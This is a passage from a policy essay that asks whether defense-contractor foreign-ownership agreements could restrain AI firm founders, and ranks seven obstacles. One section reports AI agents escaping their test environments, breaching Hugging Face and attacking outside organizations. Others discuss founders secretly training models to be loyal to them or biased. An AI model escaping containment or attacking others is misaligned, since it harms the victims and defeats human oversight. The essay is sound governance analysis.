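Other work is less closely related. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemicals, to find ways to make AI developers protect their models. Under its strictest option, a new government institute would inspect developers and suspend operations if necessary. The institute could provide the inspectors that a founder's agreement would need, but the option doesn't limit an owner's votes. Massey (2025) examines the President's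 powers over foreign access to AI models.

Nobody appears to have proposed using a proxy agreement or an SSA to restrain an American founder or parent company.

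## Where does the comparison between defense contractors and AI firms break down?

A defense contractor's agreement protects the government's secrets at a company that depends on government money, whereas an AI firm makes its dangerous product itself and sells it mainly to the public. These differences create seven problems for an agreement with an AI firm's founder or parent company, and better drafting can solve only some of them.

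A frontier AI firm has more in common with a nuclear plant than with a defense contractor. In a RAND study of other industries, Mitch and colleagues found that the National Industrial Security Program, the system behind facility clearances, exists to protect the government's own information once private firms hold it. The rules for nuclear plants and chemical sites exist because a disaster would hurt outsiders more than the company.

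The finding most directly applicable to AI firms is that a company's own assurances aren't enough. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. A committee's annual report on a founder would need outside checks too. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which regime produces the best security because so little data is public.

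### A founder could turn down the contracts

A defense contractor accepts outside directors because it would lose most of its business without a clearance. An AI firm would usually lose much less. If classified work brought in $500 million of a firm's $50 billion in revenue, the founder could keep full control by giving up 1 percent of sales. Mitch and colleagues note that firms that don't rely on government contracts can opt out of the classified program.

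The obvious remedy is to tie the agreement to something the firm can't do without, such as permission to release its most capable models. American nuclear law already takes this approach to foreign ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not license a reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that foreign interests own, control or dominate the applicant. The applicant can propose a "negation action plan", similar to the plans companies submit to DCSA.

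A planned third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, shows how much more power a license gives the government over a company than a contract does. According to NRC (2016), an American company and the French power company EDF owned the applicant, UniStar, in nearly equal shares until EDF bought out its partner in 2010. UniStar appointed an American chief executive to keep safety and security decisions under US control, but the NRC said it still couldn't issue the license, Power Magazine reported. A licensing board denied the license in August 2012, and the commissioners refused to review that decision in March 2013, according to Common Dreams (2013). UniStar couldn't avoid the foreign-ownership rule by giving up government work, because it needed the license to sell electricity to anyone.

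However, the NRC turned down a reactor that hadn't been built yet. If an AI firm's founder refused to sign an agreement, officials would hesitate to close the working firm, because that would also cut off its customers. If each new model needed a license, officials could more credibly threaten to refuse one, because customers could keep using the old models.

Congress would have to create such a license. Mitch and colleagues' mandatory option for AI security also starts with new legislation, and their cases suggest why. An electricity industry group ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress provided for penalties in 2005. The law behind the chemical rules expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them. A law for AI firms would need to:

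- cover any controlling shareholder, American or foreign
- make a signed agreement a condition of training or releasing models above a set level
- put the directors' duties under the agreement above state corporate law, which would settle a question that DCSA's agreements leave open
- have no expiry date

A founder would probably challenge the law in court, perhaps by arguing that the government was taking valuable votes without paying for them.

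Federal legislation on AI was at least under discussion in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a White House executive order, an OpenAI proposal and a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which all appeared at about the same time. OpenAI accepted in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls for laws defining which uses of frontier AI need state oversight, and for institutions that can punish violations. But a firm that supports rules for its models may still fight a limit on its founder's voting power, especially if the founder decides what the firm lobbies for.

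### It's harder to define what needs protecting

Officials mark a defense contractor's classified documents, and a security officer can lock them away. At an AI firm, much of the danger comes from researchers' skills and managers' decisions, which can't be locked away. The firm can't lock away its models' weights either, because it uses them all day to serve customers.

The weights are easier to guard than this suggests. They are large files on known computers, and customers can use a model without getting a copy. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because somebody has to reserve the computers. Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring firms to keep hostile states from reaching, stealing or altering the weights, while letting each firm choose how. The chemical program's 18 standards also let each site choose its methods, because the sites varied so much.

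The classified program mostly gives contractors detailed instructions rather than setting results they must achieve, and a security manager told the RAND team that this made the rules easier to follow. Inspectors can check fairly quickly whether a firm has followed such instructions. Under a standard based on results, inspectors have to judge whether the firm's plan would work, which takes more time and expertise.

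Firms may also stay just below any threshold. In Mitch and colleagues' example, the strictest tier starts at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A firm that used 9 × 10^25, or 10 percent less, would face yearly audits but not the government's mock attacks on its defenses.

No list of protected matters can cover every small decision or the skills of people who leave. Suppose a founder moves two researchers a month off a safety team of 30. After a year only six are left, and the founder may never have made a decision that needed the committee's approval. The committee could set a minimum size for the team, but it would have to anticipate the transfers.

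### The danger also comes from the owner's orders

DCSA's agreements are mostly meant to keep information from the foreign owner. With an AI firm's founder, the greater worry is what the founder might tell the firm to do, such as secretly train a model to favor the founder.

The defense rules do cover some orders, because harm to a classified contract is one of the two dangers in the legal test.

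A defense contractor's directors know from the contract what the company is supposed to deliver. If the owner insists on a cheaper part and the radar fails its tests, everyone can see the harm. Nobody has written a similar specification for a frontier model. Suppose the founder of an AI firm asks for a model that criticizes the firm less. This could be a sensible fix for a model that keeps recommending competitors, or a step toward one that covers up the founder's misconduct. The request fits both purposes, so the committee would have to guess which one the founder had in mind.

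Independent testers could compare the finished model's behavior with what the founder asked for and repeat their tests after each round of training. They might still miss a bias that appears only in rare situations. The proxy-style version would reduce this risk further because the founder would no longer run the firm, but many firms would consider that too great a sacrifice.

### An AI lab may need its owner

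A proxy agreement requires a company to show that it could survive without its parent, which a lab like Google DeepMind would struggle to do. The defense rules can require independence even when a company has no foreign owners. Squire Patton Boggs (2014) notes that a company with foreign lenders or foreign income may have to show that it could manage without them.

The problem is much smaller for most founders, who hold votes and lead their firms but don't supply the data centers. Their firms can raise money from other investors and rent computers from other suppliers, unless the founder's other companies own the computers the firm uses.

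A parent could sign a supply contract that guarantees the lab a fixed amount of computing power for several years and requires the committee's approval for any cut. The lab would probably outgrow that amount. If the computing power needed for a competitive model tripled every year, a contract fixed at this year's level would cover a third of next year's needs and a ninth of the following year's.

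The parent could then offer the lab more computers in return for a faster release. This bargain is more dangerous than refusing to provide computers, which would only slow the lab down and might even be safer. The agreement could forbid such a bargain, but the committee would struggle to prove that a generous budget and a hasty release were connected.

### Reviews are slower than releases

DCSA is supposed to review a foreign-owned contractor every 12 months. An AI firm that released a model every three months would release four between reviews, and its staff might use each one internally before release.

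This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because reviews don't have to happen on a fixed schedule. The security committee is already inside the company and can meet as often as necessary. One of Mitch and colleagues' options would authorize a developer for a set period, such as two years, but require a new assessment after any major change to a model. Another would require quarterly risk reports and notice of serious security incidents within 72 hours.

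Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company launched Fable 5, one of the models affected, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. The dispute was partly about a possible security flaw. A committee with agreed rules might just as quickly have found a narrower solution than a worldwide suspension.

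Keeping the rules themselves up to date would be harder. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. Guidance that old would be of little use at a frontier AI firm. Reviewing every model would also give inspectors more work, and DCSA already has too few of them.

### Agents do work that the agreements expect of people

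Foreign-ownership agreements depend on people who have something to lose. Directors sign certificates, employees with clearances can go to prison for leaking secrets, and engineers can report suspicious activity. At AI firms, AI agents now do much of the work. Agents have no careers to protect, and a background check can't establish whether they are trustworthy.

Agents at two leading firms have already escaped the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The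 Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

In these cases, the problem was the agents' own behavior, not an owner's orders, but they show that a firm with well-vetted employees can still lose control of what its systems do. The case is the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. An American law should avoid this gap, so a founder's agreement should cover models in testing as well as those on sale.

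In some ways, agents should be easier to supervise than people. The firm can record everything an agent does, limit which files it can open and test it thousands of times before giving it a job. It has no such control over an engineer who has dinner with a friend from the parent company. Mitch and colleagues also warn that government screening of employees focuses on threats such as espionage and terrorism and may miss people who are careless or want money. The head of model security could approve each agent's permissions, and the firm could make a named employee responsible for what the agent does.

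These controls have to work, though, and the agents that escaped did so from environments built for testing. Agents also weaken an informal check on the founder. A founder who wants to copy the weights or train a secretly loyal model now needs help from several employees, any of whom might refuse or tell the committee. If agents could do all of this work, the founder might not need them. The committee could require two employees to approve any agent's work on protected matters, but those employees would have to understand the work well enough to notice something wrong.

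### The government may not be the safe party

DCSA approves a contractor's independent directors, and under its proxy template the government decides what the agreement means and when it ends. This makes sense when the secrets belong to the government, but at an AI firm the government itself might seek improper control, for example to spy on its critics. A proxy agreement would have moved the founder's 60 percent of the votes to three people who need the government's approval, which could give officials a great deal of influence over the firm without buying shares.

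There is some reason to worry about government pressure on AI firms. The Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI argues that a company newly designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse the government's requests, and that without shared standards each firm has to negotiate alone. The June executive order also provides for "voluntary" government previews of models above a threshold that is classified, so the public can't check which models qualify.

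Applying DCSA's proxy template to AI firms would make matters worse, because officials could accuse directors who refused to build a surveillance tool of violating their duty to put the national interest first.

A better agreement would give the directors the narrower duty of preventing the harms on the committee's list, no matter who asked for them, including the President. The agreement would also divide the government's powers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for several partly independent centers of control that watch one another. It proposes a register of decisions that would include classified programs, keeping the contents of an entry secret but not its existence. In Mitch and colleagues' mandatory regime, the President would appoint a five-member board and the Senate would confirm it. Senate confirmation offers some protection, but one party may control both the presidency and the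 Senate.

Dividing power among several bodies helps only if they are independent. Suppose three bodies must agree before anyone can replace the directors, and each has a 20 percent chance of coming under improper control. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one president appoints the heads of all three, that chance could be close to 20 percent.

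Even a well-behaved American government might not protect other countries' interests. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that allied defenders also need the abilities governments most want to restrict, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It recommends arrangements that would preserve access for allies' cybersecurity agencies.

However, the government can already pressure AI firms without these agreements, as the June export order showed, so the agreements would add less risk than it first appears. A legal duty to refuse improper requests might even make directors bolder. But no agreement with a company could restrain a government that ignored the courts.

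### Which problems could redesign cure?

The table ranks the differences from the easiest to cure to the hardest.

| Rank | Difference | Best redesign | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | Review each major new model as well as the firm | Too few inspectors; outdated rules |
| 2 | Leverage | Require a license for each new model | Congress has to pass the law |
| 3 | Dependence on the owner | Long-term supply contracts | A parent's bargaining power as the lab grows |
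| 4 | What to protect | A list that the committee can extend | Skills and small decisions |
| 5 | The owner's orders | Committee approval and independent tests | Ambiguous requests and hidden biases |
| 6 | AI agents | Limited permissions, full records and two human approvals | Agents that escape their controls |
| 7 | Trust in the government | A narrower duty and several independent bodies | A government that ignores the law |

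Leverage ranks second because nuclear licensing shows that the remedy can work, not because Congress is likely to adopt it. The problem of AI agents could move up the table if firms learn to contain them reliably. Trust in the government would stay at the bottom, because solving that problem depends more on courts and elections than on any agreement a company can sign.

Some of these remedies conflict. Three independent bodies would take longer to decide than one, a serious drawback if they had to approve every model. It would be better to let them control only the appointment and removal of directors, which happen rarely, and leave decisions about models to the committee.
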